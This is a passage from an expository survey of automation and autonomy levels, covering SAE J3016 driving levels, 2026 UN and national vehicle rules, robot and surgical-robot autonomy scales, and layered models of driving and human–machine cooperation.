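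A hands-free system is still at Level 2 if the driver has to keep watching the road, because the SAE criteria don't mention hands. The criteria for each level are minimums, so a Level 2 system may do more than steer and control speed. It may also plan manoeuvres, which is part of the driving task, but it doesn't reach Level 3 until it also does all the detecting of and responding to objects and events on the road.

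General Motors' Super Cruise allows hands-free driving and uses a camera to check that the driver is looking at the road. Wendling told SAE International in 2021 that it was Level 2 because it could not guarantee a warning whenever something went wrong. The driver had to be prepared to act without notice if, for example, a car cut in or an object fell off a truck. She also classed Tesla's Autopilot as Level 2.

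The same overtaking manoeuvre could also be at Level 3. SAE International gives the example of a feature that passes a slower vehicle on a highway and handles all the detection and response itself. A Level 3 car might pass the truck on the same path and at the same speed as a Level 2 car, but the system rather than the person must detect a loose tyre and respond to it.

Some suppliers call the more capable Level 2 systems "Level 2+". Wendling rejected this label, and J3016 rules out fractional levels such as 2.5 because they would blur who is responsible for watching the road. The standard is right on this point, since a driver who hears that a system is "almost Level 3" may dangerously conclude that they can pay less attention to the road. But engineers and buyers need some way to distinguish a system that keeps the car in its lane from one that can overtake, and the level number doesn't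 provide it.

### The person who has to answer

At Level 3, the system drives and the person doesn't have to supervise it. The person must still be able to drive, and must respond when the system asks them to take over or when the vehicle has an obvious fault. SAE International calls this person a fallback-ready user.

SAE International distinguishes being ready to respond from monitoring. People can notice a fire alarm without listening for one. By the same reasoning, a person using a Level 3 system should notice a tyre bursting, because the car pulls hard to one side, but need not notice that the glass has fallen out of a door mirror.

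A Level 3 system has to give the person enough warning to take over. SAE International specifies that the system can continue driving for "at least several seconds" after its request, but gives no exact number. If a system allows five seconds at 120 km/h and the person needs eight to understand the situation and take over, the car travels 167 metres during the five seconds and another 100 metres before the person is ready, and the definition of Level 3 does not specify what happens in those 100 metres.

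If the person doesn't respond to a Level 3 car's request to take over, a failure mitigation strategy might stop the car in its lane and turn on the hazard lights. SAE International treats this strategy as optional and doesn't include it in the definitions of the levels. Two cars could therefore both be Level 3 even if only one of them stops when the person doesn't respond.

In the SAE International interview, Wendling said it made no sense to hand over driving in the middle of an emergency, and that a Level 3 vehicle had to deal with every urgent situation before asking for help. A system that did this reliably would rarely leave the person only a few seconds to prevent a crash, but it would still depend on the person in the calmer moments that followed, for instance when the motorway ended.

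The line between Levels 3 and 4 depends on the word "whenever" in the fourth question. Some Level 3 systems can pull onto the shoulder by themselves if there is one. Such a system is still Level 3 if it needs a person to take over when it fails on a bridge with no shoulder, even if such bridges are rare. A Level 4 system may prompt the person to drive when the motorway ends, but if they are asleep, it has to bring the car to a safe stop.

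### Remote assistance and remote driving

A driverless taxi comes up behind a double-parked van. To get past, it has to cross into the oncoming lane, which it isn't designed to do without help, so it contacts a person in an operations centre.

That person could help in two ways. In remote driving, they steer, accelerate and brake the taxi, using its cameras and a joystick. In remote assistance, they give the taxi information or an instruction, such as permission to cross the line or a path around the van, and the taxi does the driving. Wendling used this example in the SAE International interview and concluded that a taxi that needs the remote driver is at Level 3, and one that needs only the assistant is at Level 4.

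A remote driver takes over the real-time driving task, as the person in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car would, but a remote assistant never does. In one of SAE International's examples, a vehicle stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. The remote assistant sees through the camera that it is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to continue.

The distinction between remote driving and remote assistance also matters for safety, because a remote driver needs a continuous radio link. If the pictures arrive 0.3 seconds late, a car at 50 km/h has moved about 4 metres before the remote driver sees where it was. A remote assistant can take ten seconds to look at a bag while the vehicle stands still. The seabed valve required the same division of work.

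Remote driving doesn't lower the level, however, if the vehicle doesn't rely on a person for the fallback. SAE International describes a Level 4 delivery vehicle that has a fault and parks itself at the side of the road, after which a remote driver brings it back to the depot. The vehicle is still Level 4 because it had already completed the fallback alone.

J3016 doesn't limit how often a Level 4 vehicle may request assistance. A taxi that requests it every ten minutes would need many more people in the operations centre than one that requests it once a month, but both would be Level 4.

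### Are the levels in order?

SAE International states that its levels are nominal rather than ordinal, meaning that the numbers name classes without ranking them. Level 4 isn't "better" than Level 3, and companies can develop them in either order.

This is only partly convincing. Each step from Level 0 to Level 4 gives the system more to do and the person less, and the same document describes a "step-wise progression". The levels are plainly ordered by how much of the driving task the system takes on, though not by how difficult the system is to build or how useful it is.

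A system with a higher SAE level can be easier to build than one with a lower level, because the level leaves out most of what makes an environment difficult. Some airport shuttles have run for decades with no driver, on fixed courses behind barriers, and SAE International counts them as Level 4. A Level 3 system that drives on open roads among other traffic and in bad weather is much harder to build.

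SAE International acknowledges that a system's role and the conditions it works in are independent, and that its single scale combines them for simplicity. A proper description of a system includes both the level and the operational design domain, such as "Level 4, on this course, up to 40 km/h". "Level 4" alone could mean a parking system or a taxi service covering a city.

Even a Level 5 car doesn't have to drive through a flood or a white-out in which no person could drive. A company may also keep a Level 5 car out of Canada for legal or business reasons, as long as the system could drive there.

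### Words for drivers

Engineers wrote J3016 for other engineers, but the levels now appear in advertising and the news. Kim (2026) notes that the document's audience extends well beyond technical experts and that its language is not adapted for other readers. Wendling accepted part of this criticism in the SAE International interview. The committee had produced a simplified chart for the public but found no correct way to show object and event detection and response. This is the part buyers most need to understand, because it separates Level 2 from Level 3.

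Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology, proposed describing cars by what people do with their eyes and hands. Its categories are eyes-on and hands-on, eyes-on and hands-off, eyes-off and hands-off, and no driver. The motorway car is in the first category and Super Cruise is in the second, although both are Level 2 in J3016.

Mobileye's terms are probably better than the SAE levels for car buyers, because "eyes on" is an instruction a person can follow, unlike "Level 2". They are less useful for settling what happens when something goes wrong. "Eyes off" doesn't specify whether the person may sleep, or whether the car can stop safely if they don't respond. Mobileye would have to add those conditions, which distinguish Level 3 from Level 4, separately.

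### The rules in late 2026

Products on the road already span most of the scale. Super Cruise and Autopilot are Level 2. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system for motorway traffic, in Germany in 2022. Waymo's driverless taxis in US cities are Level 4, and nobody sells a Level 5 car.

For regulators, the most important line is between Levels 2 and 3. The UN rule on driver control assistance systems covers features such as hands-on lane centring with cruise control, and refers to J3016 to classify them. Under the rule, as published by EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, these systems assist the driver but never replace them or take over responsibility for the vehicle. Only an automated driving system, at Levels 3 to 5, may let the driver disengage from driving.

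In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulation adopted rules for the higher levels of automation. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The rules have two parallel texts because countries belong to different agreements and certify vehicles in different ways. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists the texts as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185.

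The UN documents divide automated features in two. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a feature of type ADSF-1 requires a fallback user and one of type ADSF-2 doesn't. With the separate rule for driver assistance, this gives three groups:

| The person's role | Category in the UN rules | Nearest SAE levels |
|---|---|---|
| Drives or supervises throughout | Driver control assistance | 2, or 1 when only steering or speed control is working |
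| Must be ready to take over | ADSF-1 | 3 |
| Has no part in the fallback | ADSF-2 | 4 and 5 |

The distinction between Levels 4 and 5 is largely unnecessary here, because the manufacturer has to declare the operational design domain anyway, and a car with no operating limits would have a very wide one.

The match with Level 3 is approximate. While the UN group was drafting its guidance, SAE International's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed clarifying that both types must aim to stop in a safe place after leaving their operational design domain. Under J3016, not every Level 3 system is expected to do that. Another paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs recommended leaving out an explanation of how the two types handle the fallback, because the group had not fully explored the matter. The group also listed remote assistance as a topic for later.

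The UN rules require more evidence than J3016, under which a maker can assign a level by stating its intention. Under the proposal summarised in UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the maker must present a safety case, which is a documented argument that its system can safely perform the entire driving task. It must also test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and monitor it after sale. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on this process than on fixed tests with pass marks. This approach suits systems that face an enormous variety of situations, but it depends heavily on how well officials can judge a maker's argument.

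UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. If more than a fifth object, the regulation fails. Otherwise it enters into force on adoption, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, however, predicted that the new rules would take effect in about a month.

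National rules mix the two vocabularies. In the United States, the road safety regulator NHTSA requires companies to report incidents involving automated driving systems and "Level 2 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems". The latter phrase combines a level from J3016 with a term that J3016 rejects as too broad, since "driver assistance" can also mean a simple warning light. In 2026, NHTSA asked to renew the reporting programme with less paperwork. When the European Commission extended its rules on automated vehicles, it changed its definitions to align them with the UN framework.

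China defines numbered levels in GB/T 40429, a recommended standard, and has also been preparing mandatory safety rules. According to UNECE, China's representative said at a UN meeting in January 2026 that the national regulation built on the draft global one and added more detailed provisions. A manufacturer selling the same car in China and Europe would then have to prove much the same things about it in both places, regardless of the level it advertises.

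## Autonomy scales for robots

The SAE levels can describe almost any car because every car has the same task. Robots do different tasks, so a scale built around steering and braking can't compare a robot that inspects pipes with one that mills bone for a knee implant. Robots' surroundings also differ. A factory arm may pick up the same part from the same place all day, while a search robot in a collapsed building can't rely on a stable floor.

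One person may also run several robots at once. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* (2026) notes that an operator must attend to a remote-controlled robot throughout its task, but can leave a delivery robot alone between orders. If each robot takes up 20% of an operator's time, one person can run at most five, and probably fewer, since two may need help at the same moment. The SAE levels don't cover this because a driver operates only one car at a time.

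Most scales for robots use the word "autonomy" instead of "automation", but they still describe how much the machine does without the person.

### Sensing, planning and acting

Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014), in *Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, define autonomy as the extent to which a robot can sense its surroundings, plan, and act towards a goal without outside control. They distinguish ten levels by considering separately who senses, who plans and who acts. Several of the levels' names match Endsley and Kaber's.

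| Level | How the person and the robot divide the work |
|---|---|
| 1. Manual | The person senses, plans and acts |
| 2. Teleoperation | The person senses and plans, and the robot helps with the action, for example by gripping |
| 3. Assisted teleoperation | The person controls the robot, which also senses obstacles and steps in to avoid them |
| 4. Batch processing | Both sense, the person plans and the robot acts |
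| 5. Decision support | Both sense and plan, the person chooses the plan and the robot acts |
| 6. Shared control with human initiative | The robot senses, plans and acts, and the person watches and steps in if it has difficulty |
| 7. Shared control with robot initiative | The robot senses, plans and acts, and asks the person for help if it has difficulty |
| 8. Executive control | The person gives a general goal and the robot does the rest |
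| 9. Supervisory control | The robot does everything, while the person monitors continuously and can override it |
| 10. Full autonomy | The robot does everything without the person |

Levels 6 and 7 differ only in whether the operator or the robot notices a problem, a distinction that no other scale in this section makes. Someone running ten robots has to watch all ten at level 6, but at level 7 can wait for a robot to ask for help. Level 7 works only if the robot can detect its own problems. For example, a robot that mistakes a jammed valve for a closed one won't ask for help.

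The order of the top levels is open to question because moving up a level can give the person more work. At level 8 the person may only have to name a destination, while at level 9 they have to monitor continuously.

Beer, Fisk and Rogers advise designers to start with the task, decide which parts of it the robot should do and how well it can do them, and only then assign a level. Designers should also consider how serious an error would be, who would be responsible for it and how complex the surroundings are. These factors influence the choice of level but aren't part of the level itself, so a robot that crosses an empty room by itself can be at the same level as one that crosses a busy hospital ward unaided.

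### Scoring the mission and the surroundings

In 2003, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began sponsoring a working group that tried to include these factors in the score. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) present the group's results in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*. They point out that a washing machine needs no help during a wash, but nobody would call it highly autonomous. ALFUS therefore scores a robot on three axes: how complex its missions are, how difficult its environment is, and how independent it is of people. The reference points below come from its 0-to-10 scale.

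| Score | Mission | Environment | Person's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The simplest tasks | Static and simple | Remote control |
| 1 | Single skills | Static and simple | Makes the decisions and sets waypoints, and is busy with the robot 66–95% of the time |
| 4 | Tasks for one vehicle, with limited planning on the move | Changing but simple | Approves decisions, 36–65% of the time |
| 7 | Team tasks, with much planning on the move | Complex, fast-changing and hostile | Sets strategic goals, 6–35% of the time |
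| 10 | Missions for several teams, planned entirely on the move | The least margin for error and the most risk | Almost none |

A robot can score differently on each axis. The washing machine would score high on independence and close to zero on the other two.

Huang and colleagues propose measuring the difficulty of an environment by dividing the number of moves a robot could make by the number that would serve its task. In an open field every move works, so the ratio is 1. If only two of eight directions work, the ratio is 4, and at a dead end, where none do, it is infinite. The ratio doesn't capture some kinds of difficulty, since a wide bridge and a narrow one may both score 1. The group therefore added a rating for tight spaces, in which a bridge only 5% wider than the robot counts as highly restrictive.

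Each axis combines many measurements, usually as a weighted average. In one example, a subtask scores 6 and 8 on two measures with weights of 1 and 1.2, and the result is (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8. Dividing by the sum of the weights, 2.2, instead of the number of measures would give about 7.1. Dividing by the number of measures lets scores exceed the maximum of 10, since two tens would give 11. Huang and colleagues left open whether the weights should add up to a fixed number, and for the time being allowed only weights of zero and one.

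Averages can also hide a serious weakness. A robot with excellent tactics but poor perception can't carry them out, so Huang and colleagues suggest using the lower score in such cases. Most of the group thought that a single number for all three axes would be too simple. For example, a robot that scores 5, 5 and 5 for mission, environment and independence has the same total as one that scores 2, 5 and 8, but a buyer would be unlikely to consider them equivalent.

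The axes also aren't fully independent, because the environment score depends partly on the robot. A wide ditch is a much more serious obstacle for a small vehicle than for a large one, while a narrow bridge is harder for the large vehicle.

*Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* (2024) criticises both ALFUS and the scale of Beer, Fisk and Rogers for reducing autonomy to one dimension, the amount of human involvement. The criticism is only partly fair to ALFUS. Its "autonomy level" refers only to the independence axis, but ALFUS is the only one of these scales that also scores the difficulty of the task and the environment.

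### Surgical robots

Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed six levels for medical robots, numbered like the SAE levels.

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 0. No autonomy | The robot follows the user's commands, even if it scales large hand movements down to small ones |
| 1. Robot assistance | The person has continuous control, and the robot guides or supports the movement |
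| 2. Task autonomy | The person starts a task, such as a row of stitches, and the robot performs it alone |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | The robot proposes strategies, and the person selects or approves one |
| 4. High autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision |
| 5. Full autonomy | The robot performs the whole operation without a person |

The line between levels 1 and 2 depends on whether the person's control is continuous or consists of separate commands. This distinction can be hard to apply, as with the Galen ES, a robot arm for throat surgery that holds a pair of forceps together with the surgeon. According to *De Novo Classification Request for Galen ES Cooperative Surgical Assistant Platform*, from the US medical device regulator FDA, a sensor measures the force of the surgeon's hand and motors move the forceps to match. The arm then keeps the forceps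 in place until the surgeon moves them again.

A surgeon might use the forceps to pull tissue tight, then leave the robotic arm to hold them there while cutting with scissors in the other hand. While the forceps are moving, the surgeon has continuous control and the arm steadies the movement, which is level 1. During the cutting, the arm holds the forceps without any continuous command, which is level 2 on a strict reading of Yang and colleagues' test. But a metal clamp would do the same, and nobody would call a clamp autonomous. Level 1 is the sensible answer for the whole job because only the surgeon decides where the forceps should go, but the test doesn't give that answer by itself.

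The level also does not indicate how quickly the surgeon can move the robot out of the way. In a simulated emergency, 15 surgeons needed an average of 14 seconds to remove the forceps after bleeding began. Nine took less than 10 seconds, but the slowest took 61. The FDA accepted these times as consistent with removing ordinary forceps by hand.

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, searched US records from 2015 to 2023 and found 49 surgical robots. They rated each by its most autonomous capability:

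| Level | Robots | Robots with clinical test data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 (86%) | 13 |
| 2 | 4 (8%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 (6%) | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | – |

The three surgical robots at level 3 mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. Level 1 includes the Galen ES and robots that a surgeon controls remotely from a console. Yang and colleagues put the remotely controlled robots at level 0, but Lee and colleagues reserve that level for surgery without robotic equipment. The same robot can therefore be rated one level higher because researchers used a different version of the scale.

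The boundary between levels 1 and 2 is no clearer in practice. The TMINI is a handheld robot for knee replacement. The FDA says it provides software-defined boundaries, and Yang and colleagues give this kind of boundary as an example of level 1. Lee and colleagues put the TMINI at level 2 and list automatic compensation for movements of the surgeon's hand among its main features. The Galen ES also steadies the hand but is rated differently. The difference might be justified because the TMINI keeps its tool to a plan made from a preoperative scan, while the Galen ES only follows the surgeon.

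Researchers disagree most about robots that cut by themselves. In *Surgery 4.0*, Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026) put robotic bone milling and laser eye surgery at level 4 and consider pacemakers level 5 "in all but name". They reason that the machine, not the surgeon's hand, changes the tissue. Lee and colleagues put a bone-milling robot at level 3 because the surgeon reviews and approves the plan. Each side is right about part of the work, since the robot does all the cutting but the surgeon makes the final decision on what to cut.

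*Toward Autonomous Clinics* (2026) offers a way to avoid this disagreement. It recommends reporting separately what the robot can do, what its software can recommend, how far the work can proceed without continuous input, and who approves, overrides and answers for it. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) describes a 2017 international technical report that already contained the same idea. That report rates medical equipment on generating, selecting, executing and monitoring options, the four functions in Endsley and Kaber's scale. The six surgical levels simplify this approach. They are easier to remember and distinguish a robot that supports the surgeon's hand from one that replaces it for a single task, but they omit the detail that would settle the argument over bone milling.

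US regulation doesn't depend on these levels. In March 2026, FDA (2026) cleared a version of the TMINI as an "orthopedic stereotaxic instrument", which is a type of device, not a level of autonomy. FDA has also said that one remotely controlled surgical system is ["not actually a robot"]. Higher levels could still change how FDA treats a product. Yang and colleagues expect that a level 5 robot, and perhaps a level 4 one, would be practising medicine, which FDA doesn't regulate.

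### What the operator has to supply

The Level of Human Control Abstraction, which Johnson, Miller and colleagues proposed in 2020, has five levels that require less and less detail from the operator. A camera drone can illustrate them:

| Level | What the operator might supply |
|---|---|
| Direct | The speed of each motor |
| Augmented | Stick movements, while a computer keeps the drone stable |
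| Parametric | A height, a heading and a speed |
| Goal-oriented | A place to fly to |
| Mission-capable | An instruction to survey a field |

Each level describes a system's current state, so one drone can move between several levels. Johnson, Miller and colleagues found all five levels among existing systems, many of which offered more than one.

This is the only scale here that sorts systems purely by the form of the command, which makes it useful for designing controls. If a system is parametric, for example, the operator needs a way to enter numbers. By contrast, a "level 2" robot on the surgical scale could be commanded through a joystick, a touchscreen or a marked scan.

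Johnson, Miller and colleagues also suggest that people need to pay less attention as their commands become less detailed. That is often true, but a system that takes less detailed commands can still need constant supervision. The driver of a hands-free Level 2 car may supply only a speed and a destination, but must still watch the road the whole time.

### Changing the level during use

In adjustable autonomy, the level changes while the robot is working. The operator may change it, or the system may change it in response to events, such as the operator becoming overloaded. Huang and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing a robot's nominal level from its level at a given moment, although they had not settled on definitions for the two.

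*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (2026) describes a household robot system with three autonomy settings. The user gives commands with an eye tracker and EEG, which picks up the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. In the most manual setting, the user steers the robot by eye, looks at an object to select it and commands each action through EEG. In the middle setting, the user looks at a landmark and the robot drives there. In the most automated setting, the user chooses a food or drink and the robot fetches it. A user could choose the most automated setting when any glass will do, and a more manual one to pick out a particular glass.

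The benefit of changing a robot's level of autonomy depends on when the level changes and whether the operator notices. If a fault drops the robot from goal-oriented to direct control, the operator has to take over the most demanding kind of control while also dealing with the fault. The operator may also have been attending to other robots, and will need time to find out what this one was doing.

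### Different levels within one decision

A level can also vary from one step of a decision to the next. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) adapts an eight-level scale that NASA engineers developed for crewed spacecraft. The original scale combines levels with a cycle of observing, orienting (interpreting the observations), deciding and acting, which closely resembles the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues. The 2026 version also names the levels and specifies how closely the person is involved. A person "in the loop" takes an active part, and a person "on the loop" monitors and can intervene.

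| Level | The person's part | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Human | Does everything | Is the loop |
| 2. Operated | Does every step, with automation as a tool | In |
| 3. Informed | Creates and assigns tasks, and supervises closely | In |
| 4. Task delegation | Chooses among proposed tasks within a time limit | In |
| 5. Play delegation | Sets goals and limits, and has some time to veto a ready-made plan | On |
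| 6. Goal delegation | Sets goals, and can intervene only after the action starts | On |
| 7. Mission delegation with veto | Sets the mission, hears about decisions only when necessary, and can override them only after the action starts | On |
| 8. Mission delegation | Sets the mission and has no further contact | Out |

The researchers applied the scale to a fleet of uncrewed boats on naval surveillance. They first designed one interface for level 4 and another for level 6. Two experts in naval operations tried them in a scenario that began calmly and ended with an acute threat. Neither level was clearly better throughout, so the researchers designed a mixture:

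- Observing is at level 6. The system gathers and filters the data, and the operator can ask for details.
- Orienting is mostly at level 6. The system interprets the data and gives its reasons, and the operator can check them against unfiltered data.
- Deciding is at level 4. The system ranks possible actions, and the operator can overrule the ranking or create a different action.
- Acting depends on the stakes. A boat may avoid a collision with another boat in the fleet by itself (level 6), but needs approval for actions that affect safety or could escalate a conflict (level 4).

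Unlike Parasuraman and colleagues' model, the mixed design allows two levels within the same stage, depending on the action. It can therefore describe a boat that steers freely but needs permission to confront another ship, which a single level cannot do.

At level 4, if the operator doesn't choose within the time limit, the system carries out its own proposal. The detailed design applies this rule even to actions that affect safety, and shows the operator a countdown. An operator who is busy with another boat could therefore "approve" a dangerous action by doing nothing. On the ten-level scale of 1978, this is a veto (level 6), not approval (level 5), so "in the loop" overstates the operator's role. For actions that affect safety, it would be safer to treat silence as a refusal, at least where waiting is safe.

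Two more experts then evaluated an interface for the mixed design. Van Tuijn and colleagues report that the experts preferred different levels for different steps, depending on the situation. The opinions of four people in total are a reasonable basis for further work but weak evidence that the design is better. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't fully evaluated its claimed advantages, such as lower workload and better situation awareness. They also list mode confusion as a risk, because an operator who must remember which actions need approval may misjudge who is in control. A useful test would measure how often operators make that mistake when several boats need attention at once.

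## Layers of the driving task and of cooperation

Layered models separate a task into parts before assigning anyone to them. In the naval surveillance fleet, for example, one part is avoiding another boat, which takes a few seconds of steering, and another is confronting a foreign ship, which can change the whole mission.

### Three layers of driving

Driving consists of too many actions to allocate between driver and machine one at a time. Schaap's (2012) thesis on how drivers respond to unexpected events describes a 1970 task analysis that divided driving into 45 subtasks and more than 1,700 elementary actions. The list was thorough, but it left out when the actions happen and how one leads to another.

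The Dutch psychologist John Michon grouped driving tasks into strategic, tactical and operational levels. The German engineer Edmund Donges divided driving into navigation, guidance and control, which largely match Michon's three levels.

| Michon | Donges | What it covers | Typical time scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Navigation | Destination, route, arrival time, and goals such as hurrying or enjoying the ride | Minutes to hours |
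| Tactical | Guidance | Manoeuvres such as overtaking and turning, and keeping a distance from other vehicles | Seconds to minutes |
| Operational | Control | Steering, accelerating and braking | Milliseconds to seconds |

In *Joint Decision Making and Cooperative Driver-Vehicle Interaction during Critical Driving Situations*, Altendorf, Weßel and colleagues treat navigation as a planning process and count only guidance and control as parts of the dynamic driving task. SAE International likewise leaves route choice out of its levels of automation.

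Normally, each layer sets the goals for the one below, so the route determines the manoeuvre, and the manoeuvre determines how the driver turns the wheel. Suppose the driver behind the truck has 10 km to go before the exit. That takes 400 seconds at 90 km/h and 300 seconds at 120 km/h, so passing saves up to 100 seconds. If the exit is 1 km away, passing saves at most 10 seconds, and a sensible driver stays behind the truck.

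Michon later added that lower levels can also influence higher ones. On an icy road, a driver whose car loses grip has to regain control before thinking about the next turn, and may miss it. A blocked road is a tactical problem that forces a strategic change, because the driver has to find another route.

Schaap tested this idea in driving simulators. Participants drove through a series of similar city intersections until they knew what to expect, and then something unexpected happened. In one version, the car ahead braked suddenly. Participants braked (an operational response), then drove more slowly and kept a larger gap for a while (tactical changes). In another version, a car suddenly accelerated out of a side street, and participants' later driving didn't change significantly. Schaap concluded that unexpected events don't all produce the same change, and that the model may need a separate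 version for each type of event. Michon's layers helped describe the drivers' responses but didn't predict them.

The boundaries between the layers are also uncertain. Schaap found that researchers disagree about which layer speed control belongs to. Some call it operational because the driver makes pedal movements lasting less than a second, and others call it tactical because it responds to other vehicles. Excessive speeding may even be strategic if the driver is trying to arrive earlier, so the same press of the accelerator can fit all three layers.

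Other researchers have changed the number of layers. Altendorf and colleagues use a version that splits guidance into choosing a manoeuvre and planning the exact path, because an automated system has to calculate a path even if a human driver never consciously plans one. Hatakka and colleagues, whom Schaap cites, added a top layer for a person's goals in life and general skills, which affect how they drive. Splitting guidance is useful for designing software, and the added top layer is useful for studying or training drivers.

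Engineers can also connect the layers to existing software. Guo, Sentouh and colleagues (2019), in *Driver–vehicle cooperation*, based a layered design for cooperation on the architectures of automated driving systems. They note that planning and control in robotics correspond to several concepts that human factors researchers use for people. A designer can therefore ask which software module should exchange information with the driver about a lane change, for example.

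Donges (2015) sees the best opportunities for driver assistance where people can't fully meet the demands of the vehicle, road and traffic (*Driver Behavior Models*). The layers help locate those gaps. For example, a driver who can't see into a blind spot needs help with a manoeuvre, while one who often drifts within the lane needs help with steering.

### How familiar the task is

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen proposed another three-part division that is easy to confuse with the task layers. He classified how a person thinks while doing a task:

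- Skill-based behaviour is automatic, as when an experienced driver follows a bend.
- Rule-based behaviour applies a known rule to a familiar kind of situation, such as "if the left lane is clear, pass".
- Knowledge-based behaviour means working out what to do when no ready-made rule fits.

Practice can move a task from knowledge-based to rule-based and then to skill-based behaviour. It doesn't move the task to another layer, since steering is still operational on a learner's first day. Hale, Stoop and Hommels combined the two divisions in 1990 in a grid that Schaap reproduces:

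| | Strategic | Tactical | Operational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-based | Finding the way in an unfamiliar area | Controlling a skid | A learner's first lesson |
| Rule-based | Choosing between familiar routes | Passing other vehicles | Driving an unfamiliar car |
| Skill-based | The daily commute | Crossing a familiar intersection | Steering through bends |

The grid shows why equating navigation with knowledge-based behaviour, as Altendorf and colleagues do, is too simple. Someone who has driven the same way to work for ten years may take every turn without thinking. Controlling a skid also looks misplaced in the grid, since it is mostly a matter of stabilising the car, which would make it operational.

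A person can behave in more than one of these ways at once, as when a driver steers automatically while working out an unfamiliar route. *Cognitive Control Dynamics for Reaching a Satisficing Performance in Complex Dynamic Situations* reviews studies of work such as flying aircraft and controlling industrial processes, and argues that several modes of thinking can operate in parallel. The balance between them shifts with the task's demands and the operator's state.

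Schaap's experiments suggest that some layers are harder to bring under conscious control than others. After the car ahead braked, drivers with a normal workload changed their general speed and distance but still slowed down for an intersection in their habitual way. Schaap attributes this to the pedal movements, which are operational and difficult to unlearn. In the second experiment, drivers who were also doing arithmetic didn't even increase their distance. Designers of an assistance system could therefore be wrong to assume that a driver who is busy with something else will become more careful after a near miss.

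### Four loops at once

In *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control*, Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau object to the idea that control moves from one layer to another. They quote Michon as saying that a model of driving should let control "switch from one level to the other", which they take to mean that control is on only one level at a time. But a driver may be keeping the car in its lane, passing a truck and watching the fuel gauge at the same time.

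Their alternative has four control loops that run at the same time. Hollnagel developed it into the Extended Control Model. The durations below come from the driving version.

| Loop | What it does | When passing the truck | Typical duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Sets the destination and the criteria for the drive | Deciding to arrive by six | Minutes, mostly before the journey |
| Monitoring | Follows traffic, hazards, signs and the state of the car, and makes plans | Noticing that the left lane is filling up | Ten minutes to the whole journey |
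| Regulating | Sets target speeds and positions relative to other traffic | Choosing a gap in the left lane | One second to one minute |
| Tracking | Corrects speed, distance and position | Keeping the car between the markings | Less than a second |

There is one more loop than Michon has layers, and the loops also divide the driving task differently. They aren't ordered by duration, since targeting takes only minutes but sets the goals for monitoring, which can last the whole journey. Monitoring also includes jobs, such as watching for hazards, that don't fit easily into a single Michon layer.

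Each loop can disturb the others. If the driver learns that a meeting starts earlier than expected, targeting changes first, and riskier manoeuvres may follow. In the other direction, a safety system that suddenly brakes the car disturbs tracking and then regulating, and a large disturbance may reach monitoring. Hollnagel and colleagues describe the driver and car as one joint system. This system has control if nothing unexpected happens, or if it can avoid the unwanted consequences when something does. It therefore has control whether the driver or the car avoids a loose tyre.

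The objection holds against models in which control jumps between layers, but not against layered models in general. Schaap uses Michon's model and describes all three layers as active at once at a city intersection. The simulator results are consistent with both views, because braking and then driving more cautiously could be a switch to a higher layer or an adjustment in loops that were already running.

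The loops may run in parallel, but Altendorf and colleagues note that a driver cannot look at the navigation display and check the blind spot at the same time. A car that shows a new route just as the driver is about to change lanes therefore creates a conflict between a strategic task and a tactical one, even though the route and the lane change may be compatible.

Hollnagel and colleagues rated the scope of automation as high for tracking, medium for regulating, and low for monitoring and targeting. These ratings no longer fit every car. A driverless taxi does the regulating and most of the monitoring itself, and the passenger mainly sets the destination.

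*Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues, 2026) used the Extended Control Model to analyse airline crews in a flight simulator. Twelve crews flew a Boeing 747 through a disrupted approach, an autopilot that stopped following the chosen heading, and a bird strike that disabled one engine and damaged two. Ten other crews, flying an Airbus A330, dealt with an overheating engine and a lightning strike that made the automatic thrust control unreliable. The researchers had invented the thrust control fault, so the manuals didn't describe it.

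The researchers traced what each crew and its automation did in the four loops. Their analyses agreed with ratings by industry experts, and crews that performed well moved between the loops frequently and regularly. This is better evidence for the loops than a list of examples, since the analyses could have disagreed with the ratings. The result doesn't establish that moving between loops causes good performance, because a crew that has the aircraft under control also has more time to reconsider where to land.

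### Interference and know-how

A division of the task doesn't show whether the person and the machine help each other. For example, a driver and a lane-centring system may both be steering but pushing the wheel in opposite directions.

In the 1990s, the French psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc defined cooperation in terms of interference, meaning any effect, harmful or not, of one agent's activity on another's. Two agents are cooperating if each has goals and can interfere with the other's goals, resources or procedures, and each tries to manage the interference to make the other's work or their common task easier. Hoc and Marie-Pierre Lemoine applied this definition to air traffic control.

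On the motorway, the driver and lane centring share a resource, the steering wheel. When the driver wants to pass the truck, their goals also conflict, because lane centring keeps the car in its lane. The system manages this interference by pausing while the indicator is on. This cooperation is very limited, because the system follows one fixed rule and would also pause if the driver knocked the indicator on by accident. Hoc accepted that one side may meet his conditions more fully than the other.

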